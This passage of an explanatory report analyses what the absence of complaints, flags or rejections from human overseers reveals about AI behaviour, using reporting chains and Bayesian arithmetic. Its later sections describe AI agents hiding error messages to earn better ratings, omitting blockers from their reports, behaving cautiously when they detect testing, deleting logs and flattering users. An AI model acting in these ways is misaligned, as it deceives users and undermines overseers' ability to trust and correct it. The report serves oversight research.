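# What silence from human overseers tells us about AI behavior

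## Who oversees AI systems and what their silence can mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people a way to object to what an AI system does. Some are raters or testers who work for the company that built the system. Far more are ordinary users with a thumbs-down button and perhaps a complaint form. Most of the time none of them objects, and developers, regulators and researchers have to decide how much they can infer from that silence about the system's behavior.

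Silence from overseers is sometimes strong evidence about how an AI system behaves. If a popular chatbot began answering every question in Latin, users would complain within minutes, so an hour without complaints is good evidence that it hasn't. Even a year without complaints is much weaker evidence that the chatbot doesn't give slightly worse medical advice to people who write poor English, because hardly anyone can compare the answers.

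In this report, an overseer is anyone in a position to object to what an AI system does. Misbehavior is conduct by an AI system that breaks its developer's stated rules or harms someone, whether or not anyone objects. Silence is the absence of a report, flag, complaint or rejection where an overseer could have made one. Underreporting is the gap between how much misbehavior occurs and how much people report.

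### Five groups of overseers

Users are the largest group of overseers. They give explicit feedback when they rate an answer or complain about it, and implicit feedback when a developer infers something from what they say or do next, such as rephrasing a question. A silent user gives only implicit feedback, if any. Users also see only part of the harm. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 incidents from two public databases and found that most harmed people who were not using the system, such as the unknowing subject of a faked video. The most common cause was malicious use, where the user got what they wanted and had no reason to complain. Incident databases have biases, so the proportion may not hold for AI harm in general, but users' satisfaction is clearly poor evidence that third parties were not harmed.

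Paid raters judge a model's answers during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines reinforcement learning as improving a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgments. Typically, a rater sees two answers and picks the better one. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, and then trains the AI system to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. Raters have to give a judgment, so their silence consists of not flagging a problem. For example, a rater might pick the better of two answers without marking that both cite a court case that never existed.

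Reviewers approve or reject the actions of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent by default asks the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Silence then means that the user didn't reject the action, which in practice means they clicked "approve". Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which Anthropic found that experienced users shift towards automatic approval and step in when something looks unusual. For these users, silence means that they didn't interrupt the agent, and the log doesn't show whether they were at their desks.

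Red-teamers search systematically for a system's vulnerabilities and for ways to misuse it, often by looking for inputs that make it behave badly. A red-teamer is silent when they submit a report with no findings, or leave out a finding that seemed too minor to write up.

The last group, monitoring staff, collect and check data about how a system behaves in use after its release. This is called deployment monitoring. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, drew on three workshops and a literature review to describe the practice and its gaps. It sorts monitoring into six categories, including functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Staff cannot read millions of conversations, so automated filters usually select what an analyst sees. An analyst's silence can therefore mean that the filter flagged nothing, or that it flagged many conversations and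 the analyst dismissed them all.

### From misbehavior to report

Misbehavior has to pass through several steps, which make up the reporting chain, before it becomes a report that someone acts on. In an invented case that can illustrate every step, a chatbot helps a woman with her tax return and makes up a deduction.

First, the misbehavior has to happen where someone can see it. The false deduction is on her screen, but if an agent had filed the return by itself, the deduction might be in a log that nobody opens. Then she has to notice it, which takes some knowledge of tax law, and attribute it to the AI. If the tax office rejects the claim eight months later, she may well blame the tax office or her own typing. She also has to judge it worth reporting, which she may not if the sum is small, and then report it. Someone at the company has to record the report under a heading where the right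 people will find it. Finally, someone has to act on it.

Researchers who count AI incidents face much the same problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel with six filters that an incident must pass through to enter a public incident database. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Step in the reporting chain | Nearest filter in Mengesha and colleagues |
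|---|---|
| The misbehavior happens where someone can see it | Detection: the harm occurs and is detectable |
| Someone notices it | No separate filter |
| That person attributes it to the AI | Attribution: someone recognises the harm as an AI failure |
| That person judges it worth reporting | No separate filter |
| That person reports it | Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches someone who reports it |
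| Someone records the report | Capture: the database picks up the report; within scope: the report fits the database's definitions |
| Someone acts on it | None: the funnel ends at the database |

One of their filters, recording, doesn't fit well in the table. It requires that someone creates a record of the harm and that the record survives. They place it before reporting, which makes sense for their purpose because the person who reports an incident to the public is often a journalist or a lawyer who needs a document to work from. A user who presses a thumbs-down button needs no document, and the recording comes afterwards. The reporting chain also separates what a person can notice from what she does notice, and noticing from caring enough to act. These distinctions matter much more for interpreting a user's silence than for counting news stories.

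The general idea is older than AI. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), the legal scholars William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat asked how an injury turns into a legal dispute. The injured person has to perceive the injury (naming), hold someone responsible (blaming) and demand a remedy (claiming). They held that only a tiny fraction of the events that could lead to a lawsuit or other formal dispute do so, and that the early stages determine which cases arrive as well as how many. Kritzer, who later recast the scheme as a series of barriers, calls the first one the "recognition barrier" and keeps the term "unperceived injurious experiences" for injuries that never cross it. A person with such an injury stays silent because she doesn't know she has anything to report.

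Work on AI incidents gives some idea of which cases are lost at each step. Slow harms such as growing dependency on a chatbot rarely produce a single event that anyone could report, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children. All of these incidents reached the record through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account. Attribution takes some technical knowledge, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found little work on how to help voluntary reporters who lack it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that incident databases rely on media coverage and so overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. None of these works measures how many cases each step loses, but they make it unlikely that all kinds of misbehavior are lost at the same rate.

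### Why small losses add up

Sensitivity, written *s*, is the chance that a report arrives when misbehavior has occurred. Because a misbehavior has to pass every step, *s* is the product of the chances of passing each one, given that it has passed the steps before. Take an invented example with three steps, and suppose that the others never fail. Users notice half of all cases of some misbehavior. They attribute 40% of the cases they notice to the AI, and they report 10% of the cases they attribute to it:

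*s* = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2%.

Out of 1,000 cases, users notice 500, attribute 200 to the AI and report 20, so 980 go unreported. The last step is perhaps the only one that looks disastrous, but even if the developer made reporting so easy that everyone who blamed the AI also reported it, *s* would rise only to 20%, and 800 cases would still go unreported.

The words "given that it has passed the steps before" matter because people who pass one step tend to pass the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the users are engineers, who notice 90% of faults and trace 80% of those to the AI. The other half are newcomers, who notice 10% and trace 20% of those. The average noticing rate and the average tracing rate are both 50%, and multiplying them gives an estimate that 25% of faults pass both steps. The true figure is 37%, because the engineers do nearly all of the noticing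 and are also better at tracing. Multiplying averages from separate surveys can therefore give the wrong answer, and here it would understate how well the overseers do.

Mengesha and colleagues hold that the biases along their funnel "compound multiplicatively", so that some kinds of incident are far likelier than others to get through. A chatbot's shocking output that spreads on social media and prompts a public statement from the company has a high chance. Their example of an incident with a low chance is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thinking in one major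 database, while their own rough estimate was that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 4 million US conversations. Nobody could have guessed the larger figure from the smaller one, although the two don't count the same thing, since most such conversations presumably did not end in injury, and the larger figure generalises from a single company's data.

### What silence is mistaken for

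To a developer, the 980 unreported cases look the same as conversations in which nothing went wrong, because neither produced a report. The developer can easily make up an explanation of what the users thought.

People can approve of an AI system's output only after examining it, but they can stay silent without looking at it. Silence therefore does not establish approval, though approval is the most flattering explanation for it. A user who reads an answer carefully and likes it can leave the rating box empty, as can a user who skims the answer and believes a false sentence in it.

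Indifferent users notice a fault but don't mind it, so they don't think it's worth reporting. Other silent users mind a good deal but can't find the reporting form or don't expect an answer. Anyone who takes their silence for indifference will misjudge how serious the problem is, even with an accurate count of complaints.

Some users are silent because they have left. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a disappointing product or organization: exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means speaking up. In an example from Lowenstein (2025), a restaurant customer who tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked sends a clear message, while one who stops coming sends a much vaguer one, because the owner can't tell whether the hamburger was the reason. Hirschman also thought that easy exit weakens voice. Switching to a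 rival chatbot is easy, so his theory would predict that many dissatisfied users leave and few complain. The political scientist Brian Barry objected in 1974 that people decide separately whether to leave and whether to speak. Quiet customers may therefore have left or stayed, and a count of complaints can't be used to distinguish them.

Finally, a report that was made but ignored can be mistaken for silence. The overseer raised the problem, but others failed to record the report or act on it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model despite the doubts of some of its own testers. To an outsider who sees only that the product shipped without a public warning, this looks like silence. It needs a different remedy, because a better complaint form doesn't help if the company sets complaints aside.

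Real cases can be harder to classify. Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer for permission to run a long command. He clicks "approve" without reading it, and the command deletes his backups. The log shows an approval with his name and the time. Under the definitions used here, this is silence, because he could have rejected the command but didn't, and he formed no judgment of it. If he had read the command and thought it safe, the click would have been a real approval, though a mistaken one, and the log would look the same. The time between the request and the click might help distinguish the two cases, since nobody reads a long command in half a second.

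Suppose a user catches an agent lying about whether it ran a test. She posts a screenshot on X, sends nothing to the developer and moves to a competitor. This is both exit and voice, but on the developer's own feedback channel it is silence. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) analysed more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that users or developers don't share. We don't know how many of those people also told the developer. Any who didn't had noticed the behavior, blamed the AI for it and cared enough to post about it, but a developer who counted only thumbs-down clicks would have assumed they were satisfied.

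## When the absence of a report is evidence that nothing went wrong

A developer who concludes from an empty complaints folder that its chatbot behaves well is making an argument from silence. Historians use this term for the inference that something didn't happen because no surviving document mentions it. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) explains how such arguments work with a Sherlock Holmes story in which someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night and the dog there doesn't bark. Holmes concludes that the dog knew the thief. This is a good inference because the dog was in the stable and would have barked at a stranger. If the dog had been deaf and asleep, its silence would not have been evidence that it knew the thief.

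### What the argument assumes

For an AI system, the argument from silence has five premises:

1. If the system had misbehaved, someone could have seen it.
2. Someone who could see it would have noticed it.
3. Someone who noticed it would have reported it.
4. The report would have reached us.
5. No report has reached us.

Suppose that if an AI system had misbehaved, an overseer would have noticed and would have reported it. If there was no report, it follows that the system didn't misbehave. The logic is valid, but each "would have" can mean anything from near certainty to a vague hope.

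Sometimes nobody can see the misbehavior. Suppose a hiring model ranks a qualified applicant too low because of her name. She sees only a rejection email, and the recruiter sees only the top ten applicants, so neither can tell that the model misranked her.

People often fail to notice faults they could see. The same problem arises with historical documents. In their *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898), the French historians Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos observed that anyone who collects records of a particular kind of event, such as earthquakes or stranded whales, learns that these events are much more common than people think.

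People who do notice a problem may have reasons to keep quiet, or someone may silence them. Langlois and Seignobos attributed the belief in the "good old times" to this kind of silence. Careless historians find no document that mentions peasants complaining or officials abusing their power, and conclude that nobody was suffering, when the authorities had kept such complaints out of the record. An office worker whose manager chose the company's AI system may also hesitate to criticise it.

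Reports can also get lost. Some historians told Langlois and Seignobos's generation not to worry about lost documents, arguing that people would have preserved anything important. Langlois and Seignobos replied that manuscripts survive by pure chance. A company that automatically closes complaints after 30 days makes the same mistake as those historians if it assumes that the closed complaints were trivial.

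Even the last premise, that no report has arrived, can be false. An analyst might search the complaints for "deception" and find nothing because the support team filed the relevant one under "billing".

Langlois and Seignobos accepted the argument from silence in only two cases. In the first, the author set out to list every fact of a certain kind and knew them all. The *Notitia dignitatum*, a late Roman register, named all the provinces of the Empire, so a province missing from it didn't exist at the time. In the second, the fact is so striking that the author couldn't have left it out. Gregory of Tours wrote about the lives of the Frankish kings, and if the Frankish people had held regular assemblies, he could hardly have done so without mentioning them.

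If software automatically logs every command an AI agent runs, a command missing from the log didn't run. A complaints folder is less complete, because users don't set out to report every fault. But a lack of complaints can still be good evidence against very conspicuous misbehavior, such as a chatbot answering every user in the wrong language.

### How much one silence is worth

Concluding that nothing went wrong because nobody reported a problem is a form of the "argument from ignorance", which infers that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true. According to *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005), this argument has counted as a fallacy since John Locke. Doctors know the warning as the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which is also the title of a short article by Altman and Bland (1995).

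Altman and Bland's main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which gave them a 5% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for if it existed. They didn't detect it and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their data were compatible with cure rates that differed by up to 20 percentage points. In another case, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had a statistically significant result. The pooled data showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22%, so anyone who took the other 19 trials as evidence against the drugs would have been badly wrong. Altman and Bland advise readers who hear that "there is no evidence" for something to ask first whether there is any information at all.

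If a complaint would make us think misbehavior more likely, then the lack of a complaint has to make us think it less likely, at least slightly. Our estimate before we look is an average of the estimates we would reach after a complaint and after silence, so those two can't both be higher than it. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore false if taken literally, though it is good advice. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), measures the strength of such evidence by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. His main example is fossils. Failing to find a fossil intermediate between two species counts against their having a common ancestor, but usually only a little, because most animals leave no fossil that anyone will find.

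The same measure works for overseers. Besides the sensitivity *s*, it needs the false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a report arrives when no misbehavior has occurred. Take 100,000 commands that a coding agent asks permission to run, and suppose that 1,000 of them are dangerous. The user rejects a share *s* of the dangerous commands and a share *f* of the safe ones. He therefore approves 1,000 × (1 − *s*) dangerous commands and 99,000 × (1 − *f*) safe ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that an approved command is dangerous, and the general formula is

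posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*).

The prior odds, here 1,000 to 99,000, are the odds before we know whether the user objected, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio of silence. If it is below 1, silence is evidence of good behavior, and the closer it is to 0, the stronger the evidence. If it is exactly 1, silence isn't evidence either way.

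Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides realistic numbers. In an experiment, paid testers rejected a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so 3% is a reasonable guess for *f*. With these figures, the user approves 864 dangerous commands and 96,030 safe ones, so about 0.89% of approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands. In the same experiment, an automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If its false-alarm rate were also 3%, only 0.11% of the commands it let through would be dangerous.

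| Sensitivity (*s*) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| 13.6% | 0.89 | 0.89% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.52% |
| 89% | 0.11 | 0.11% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01% |

*The table assumes a prior of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.*

An approval by a typical tester therefore hardly changes the estimate, while a rejection raises it from 1% to 4.4%. This asymmetry is typical of overseers who seldom object. Their objections are worth investigating, but we should expect them to be silent whether or not something went wrong.

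The top row of the table corresponds to the trial of treatments for bleeding veins. By the usual convention, a trial has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result when the treatments don't differ. This trial also had only a 5% chance when they did differ, so *s* equalled *f* and the lack of a significant result gave no evidence about whether they differed.

Silence multiplies the prior odds of a problem, so the conclusion still depends on them. If 20% of an agent's commands were dangerous, a command approved by a user who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands would still have about an 18% chance of being dangerous. Two people with different priors can therefore agree on how much evidence an approval provides and still disagree about whether to run the command.

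Sensitivity falls quickly when silence is second-hand. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, examined a Victorian argument that Papias, a second-century bishop, didn't know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's work is lost, so the argument relied on the historian Eusebius, who had read it and didn't mention that Papias knew these Gospels. J. B. Lightfoot objected that this builds one argument from silence on another. For a mention to reach us, Papias had to notice the Gospels' standing and write about it, and his text had to survive. The same three things then had to happen with Eusebius.

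Milstead quantified this by extending a method of the philosopher Timothy McGrew. Suppose someone initially thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. If a report of it would have to pass three steps, with a 90% chance of passing each, silence raises their confidence that it didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If the chance at each step is 67%, their confidence stays below 60%. With six steps at 60% each, it rises only to about 51%. A regulator who relies on a company's statement that it received no serious complaints is in much the same position as the readers of Eusebius. For a problem to reach the regulator, users had to notice it and complain, and then the company's staff had to recognise the complaints as serious and pass them on.

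Some scholars doubt that such calculations help. In 1966 the philosopher John Lange thought that finding the probabilities for a unique historical event might be impossible, and that historians would have to rely on their hunches. AI developers are better placed than historians because the same kinds of misbehavior happen many times, and because developers can plant a known fault and count how many people report it.

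Brewer (2024), in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, notes that researchers who study the distant past often treat a lack of evidence as informative even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer explains that this gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. An AI developer could similarly treat a month without complaints as a reason to check that the complaint form works. This is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't make the silence stronger evidence, because the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 when nobody expected a complaint.

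### Zero reports from many interactions

Developers usually want to know how often a system misbehaves, rather than whether it misbehaved in one conversation. Surgeons faced the same question when keyhole surgery spread and some announced that none of their patients had died. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) examined published series of these operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. It calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 0.4% or even 12%, depending on the series.

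The "rule of three", a formula from the statistician James Hanley, estimates how high a failure rate could be when no failures have occurred. If an operation goes wrong at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* independent operations all go well is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which shrinks as *r* rises. At a rate of about 3/*n* this chance is 5%, so any higher rate would produce a clean series less than one time in 20. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound on the rate.

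Surgeons can safely assume that someone will notice a lost leg. AI overseers miss a lot, so for them the formula needs a correction. If there are no false alarms, an interaction produces a report only when the system misbehaves and someone reports it, which has a probability of *r* × *s*. Zero reports in *n* interactions therefore put a bound of 3/*n* on *r* × *s*, and the bound on the misbehavior rate itself is

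*r* ≤ 3/(*n* × *s*).

| Sensitivity (*s*) | Upper bound on the misbehavior rate | Cases in 10,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 13.6% | 0.22% | 22 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 150 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 3,000 |
| 0.03% | 100% | 10,000 |

*The table assumes zero reports in 10,000 interactions.*

Silence across *n* interactions provides as much evidence as *n* × *s* perfectly checked ones. In the invented example of users who rarely notice, attribute and report a fault, the sensitivity is 2%, so 10,000 silent interactions are equivalent to 200 checked ones. A developer with a reliable way of checking could learn as much from a random sample of 200 conversations, without having to guess how attentive the users were. If *n* × *s* is 3 or less, as in the last row, the system could have misbehaved every time.

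In practice the sensitivity is often little more than a guess. If it could be anywhere between 0.1% and 10%, the bound in this example could be anywhere between 30% and 0.3%. Mengesha and colleagues recommend declining to give an estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They also warn that a raw count of incidents mixes how readily people report, how much they use the system and how often that use causes harm. For example, a count of zero can mean that hardly anyone has tried the feature.

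The rule of three also leaves out anything we knew beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses how to include it. Suppose that a developer's experience with similar systems is worth about 100 clean cases. After another 20 clean cases, the upper bound is about 2.5%, compared with about 14% from the 20 cases alone. Almost all of the reassurance comes from assuming that the new system resembles the old ones. That may be reasonable for a small update, but it is much less so for a model with new abilities.

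Even with perfect overseers, silence is far stronger evidence against common misbehavior than against rare misbehavior. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the hypothesis that a system causes harm at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean tests are enough to halve the odds of the worse hypothesis, and 458 reduce them to a tenth. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean tests only multiply the odds by 0.77, because even a system with the higher rate will probably get through 520 tests without a failure.

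How the developer decides when to stop counting matters too. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time. After each failure, the developer makes a fix that doesn't work and restarts the count. The developer releases the system after 299 clean tests in a row, which by the rule of three shows that the failure rate is at most 1%. Each attempt has only a 5% chance of reaching 299, but a developer willing to make 20 attempts has a 64% chance of reaching 299 at least once.

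Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, designed a method that puts an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure that hasn't come up before. It assumes that developers can fix or plan for the kinds they already know. The idea goes back to a 1953 statistical method that can estimate the chance that the next animal one meets belongs to a new species. The new bound holds however often developers check the results, so they can stop testing when they are satisfied. The test tasks must resemble real use or differ from it in a known way. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise failures, although a cheap automated judge can do some of the checking. If even the most careful reviewer can't recognise some kind of failure, the method counts those outputs as successes.

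### When everyone misses the same thing

All of these formulas treat the silences as independent, meaning that one overseer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that another will miss it. This is rarely true. Suppose that half of all faults are invisible to every reviewer, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the rest. Each reviewer then catches 40% of all faults and misses 60%. If there are no false alarms, someone who assumes independence will multiply the odds of a fault by 0.6 for each silent reviewer. After ten silent reviewers, they will have multiplied the odds by about 0.006 and will be far too confident that there is no fault.

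The reviewers' silence should multiply the odds of a fault by 0.5, because ten reviewers will almost certainly catch any fault they can see but can't see half of the faults. If the prior chance of a fault is 1%, the chance after their silence is still about 0.5%, while someone who assumed the reviewers were independent would put it at about 0.006%. Adding 1,000 more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help, because no number of them can do more than halve the odds.

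Sober discusses a fishing example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington that has the same structure. Someone catches 50 fish, all longer than ten inches, and infers that the lake contains no small fish. Then they discover that smaller fish can swim through the holes in the net. They need a finer net, because casting the same one again would still miss the small fish. Similarly, ten programmers who review an AI-written program for a hospital may all miss that it confuses two units of dosage, which one pharmacist might spot at once. If the pharmacist could see half of the faults that programmers can't, her silence could lower the factor from 0.5 to about 0.25.

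Dependence also affects what we should count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports a test in which none of 20 physical components triggered a false detection, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Counting each component separately for each operating condition gives zero out of 54 and a tighter bound of 5.4%, but the paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components. This seems right, because two measurements of one component are likely to go wrong together. Similarly, 10,000 conversations may come from only 50 customers. If some customers never complain, the number of independent silences may be much closer to 50 than to 10,000. With 50, the upper bound would be about 3/50, or 6%.

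An AI system can itself create this kind of dependence. Kaur considers a model that works out that it is being tested and behaves cautiously in every test. The clean results then all depend on that one decision, and more tests can't raise the total evidence above a fixed limit.

### When silence counts against the system

If the sensitivity is lower than the false-alarm rate, the likelihood ratio is above 1 and silence becomes evidence of misbehavior. This happens whenever people object less often to bad behavior than to good behavior.

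Suppose a chatbot reviews business plans, and we want to know whether it is honest or flatters every user. The honest version tells people when their plan will lose money, and 3% of users complain. The flattering version praises every plan, and only 1% of users recognize the flattery and complain. Then *f* = 3% and *s* = 1%. The chance that 100 users in a row stay silent is 0.97^100, or 4.8%, if the chatbot is honest, and 0.99^100, or 37%, if it flatters them. The silence therefore multiplies the odds of flattery by about 7.7. Someone who initially put the chance of flattery at 1% should now put it at about 7%.

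Each complaint, on the other hand, would cut the odds of flattery to a third. A developer who celebrates a fall in complaints after an update may have drawn exactly the wrong conclusion. The calculation again requires 100 independent users, and 100 conversations with one user who never complains would tell us far less.

Misbehavior can also reduce the number of reports by making them harder to send. In Langlois and Seignobos's example of the peasants, a government that abuses its subjects is also more likely to suppress their complaints. An AI agent that deletes its own logs would have a similar effect.

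A complete lack of rejections can also be a sign that the reviewer isn't checking. If a careful reviewer rejects 3% of harmless commands by mistake or out of caution, the chance that she approves 200 in a row is only 0.2%. If we initially thought there was a 10% chance that she approves everything without reading it, 200 approvals in a row would raise that to about 98%. Her record would then be strong evidence that she isn't reading the commands, so it would be little evidence of how the agent behaves. A reviewer whose agent runs only simple commands might have nothing to reject, but a complaints channel that used to receive a few mistaken complaints every day and now receives none is probably broken.

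### Silence from people who want to give good news

Most users don't particularly want to vouch for an AI system, but some people do, such as a company that sells it or a contractor who tested it and hopes for more work. They would want to report that all was well if they truthfully could, so their silence is suspicious.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. For example, there might be five AI vendors, with 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of their customers reporting a serious fault last year. Each vendor can publish its audited figure or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one. If they all say nothing, buyers assume that each has the average figure of 3%, so the vendors with 1% and 2% gain by publishing. The average among the silent vendors then rises to 4%, so the vendor with 3% also gains by publishing. That raises the average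 to 4.5%, and the vendor with 4% publishes too. Only the worst vendor is still silent, so buyers can infer that its figure is 5%.

This rarely works so neatly in practice, because the argument depends on several conditions. Publishing has to be free or cheap. If it cost each vendor more than the value of a two-point improvement in its reputation, even the best vendor would publish nothing, and a silent vendor could have any figure from 1% to 5%. Buyers also have to notice that a figure is missing, which is hard when a product page is full of other numbers.

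Perhaps most importantly, buyers have to know that the vendor has counted its complaints. Suppose that vendors with bad figures never publish them, and that 10% of vendors with good records also stay silent because they never counted. Silence then multiplies the odds of a bad record by ten. If 80% of vendors with good records never counted, silence multiplies the odds by only 1.25, so buyers can't easily tell which silent vendors have bad records. This also gives a vendor that expects a bad figure a reason not to count, since it would then have no figure to suppress.

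People seem to reason about silence in roughly this way. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, asked 325 British participants to read short dialogues about a politician who ignores a question about the government's tax reforms. When the question was whether the reforms had made the nation wealthier, his silence made participants think they hadn't. The effect was stronger when he was the finance minister than when he was a junior member of parliament, who might not know. It was also stronger when someone asked him in parliament, where lying was illegal in the story, than when a journalist asked him in the street. A model of the politician's motives and knowledge predicted 98% of the variation in the average answers across the eight versions of the dialogue. But the participants were told that he had ignored a question, and people who buy or regulate AI systems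 often have to work out for themselves that an answer is missing.

The penalty for lying matters because a biased person who can lie safely has no reason to stay silent. In Young and colleagues' model, such a person makes the false claim. This suggests that silence is more informative when someone has asked a direct question and a false answer would bring a penalty. Suppose a reviewer whose bonus depends on a product launch never volunteers a concern, which is weak evidence that she has none. But if her employer asks her to confirm in writing that she found no serious faults, and she avoids answering, there is a good chance that she found some.

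## Misbehavior that people do not notice

Many overseers are silent because they never noticed that anything was wrong, unlike a reviewer who knows about faults and avoids a question about them.

People fail to notice AI misbehavior for five main reasons. The misbehavior may happen out of view, as when an agent deletes a file and doesn't mention it. It may be in plain view but take expertise or time to recognize, like a subtle bug in a long program. The harm may come months later, or build up in steps too small to notice. Or it may fall on someone who never sees the conversation. The user may also welcome the misbehavior, as people often welcome flattery.

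One case can involve several of these. Suppose a chatbot, having heard only a man's side, assures him that his wife is manipulating him. He is pleased to hear it, his wife never sees the conversation, and the marriage breaks up a year later.

### Work done out of view

People who use AI agents usually judge them by a summary of the work and perhaps a log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what can happen when a developer trains a system on such judgments. In its main example, an agent tries and fails to install graphics software. The agent can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so that the computer discards it. A rater who compares the two logs prefers the one without the message, so training rewards the agent for hiding errors.

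Let *G* be the true value of what the agent did, and *G_obs* the value the rater expects after seeing the log. Lang and colleagues define the rater's overestimation error as max(0, *G_obs* − *G*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0, and that a rater who sees no error message thinks there is a 90% chance that the installation worked. She then values a clean log at 0.9 and a log with an error at 0. If the installation fails and the agent hides the error, the agent receives 0.9 instead of 0, and the overestimation error is 0.9.

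Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". An agent can also do worse work to make a good impression, for example by filling the log with details that nobody needs. They call this "overjustification". They proved that if the same events always produce the same log, an agent that maximises such ratings either does the job as well as possible or shows at least one of these two behaviors.

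The proof assumes that the rater doesn't know how the agent tends to behave. If she knew exactly how often it hid errors, and reasoned perfectly, her ratings would be right on average. A real rater knows much less. She argues from silence herself when she sees no error message and concludes that there was no error, which works only as long as errors produce messages. If the developer then takes her silence as evidence that the agent behaves well, that conclusion depends on hers.

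Current models also leave things out when they report on their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that these two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI seems to call this kind of omission "Blocker Deception", the heading of a page in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

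Omissions are often harder to notice than false statements, because the reader has no statement to check. Suppose a manager asks an agent for the year's total sales, and the file for March is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven months and presents the result as the total. Unless the manager already has a rough idea of the right figure, she has no reason to doubt it. Omissions also make complaints harder to interpret. Complaints should fall if a new version of the agent takes fewer improper actions, but they might also fall if it omits more obstacles from its reports, since users would learn about fewer of them. If both happened, the developer couldn't tell how much of the fall came from better behavior.

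### Judgments that take expertise or time

An overseer who can see everything an AI did may still lack the skill or time to judge it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how many errors people miss in a few minutes, and whether RLHF makes them miss more. They used two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. The other wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

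The table gives the share of wrong outputs that the evaluators recognized as wrong, which is their sensitivity.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | A preference model's score, based on people's judgments of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading questions | A preference model's score, based on chatbot users' general preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
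| Programming | Passing two simple tests, to imitate how people check programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

*Calculated from the rates at which evaluators in Wen and colleagues accepted wrong outputs.*

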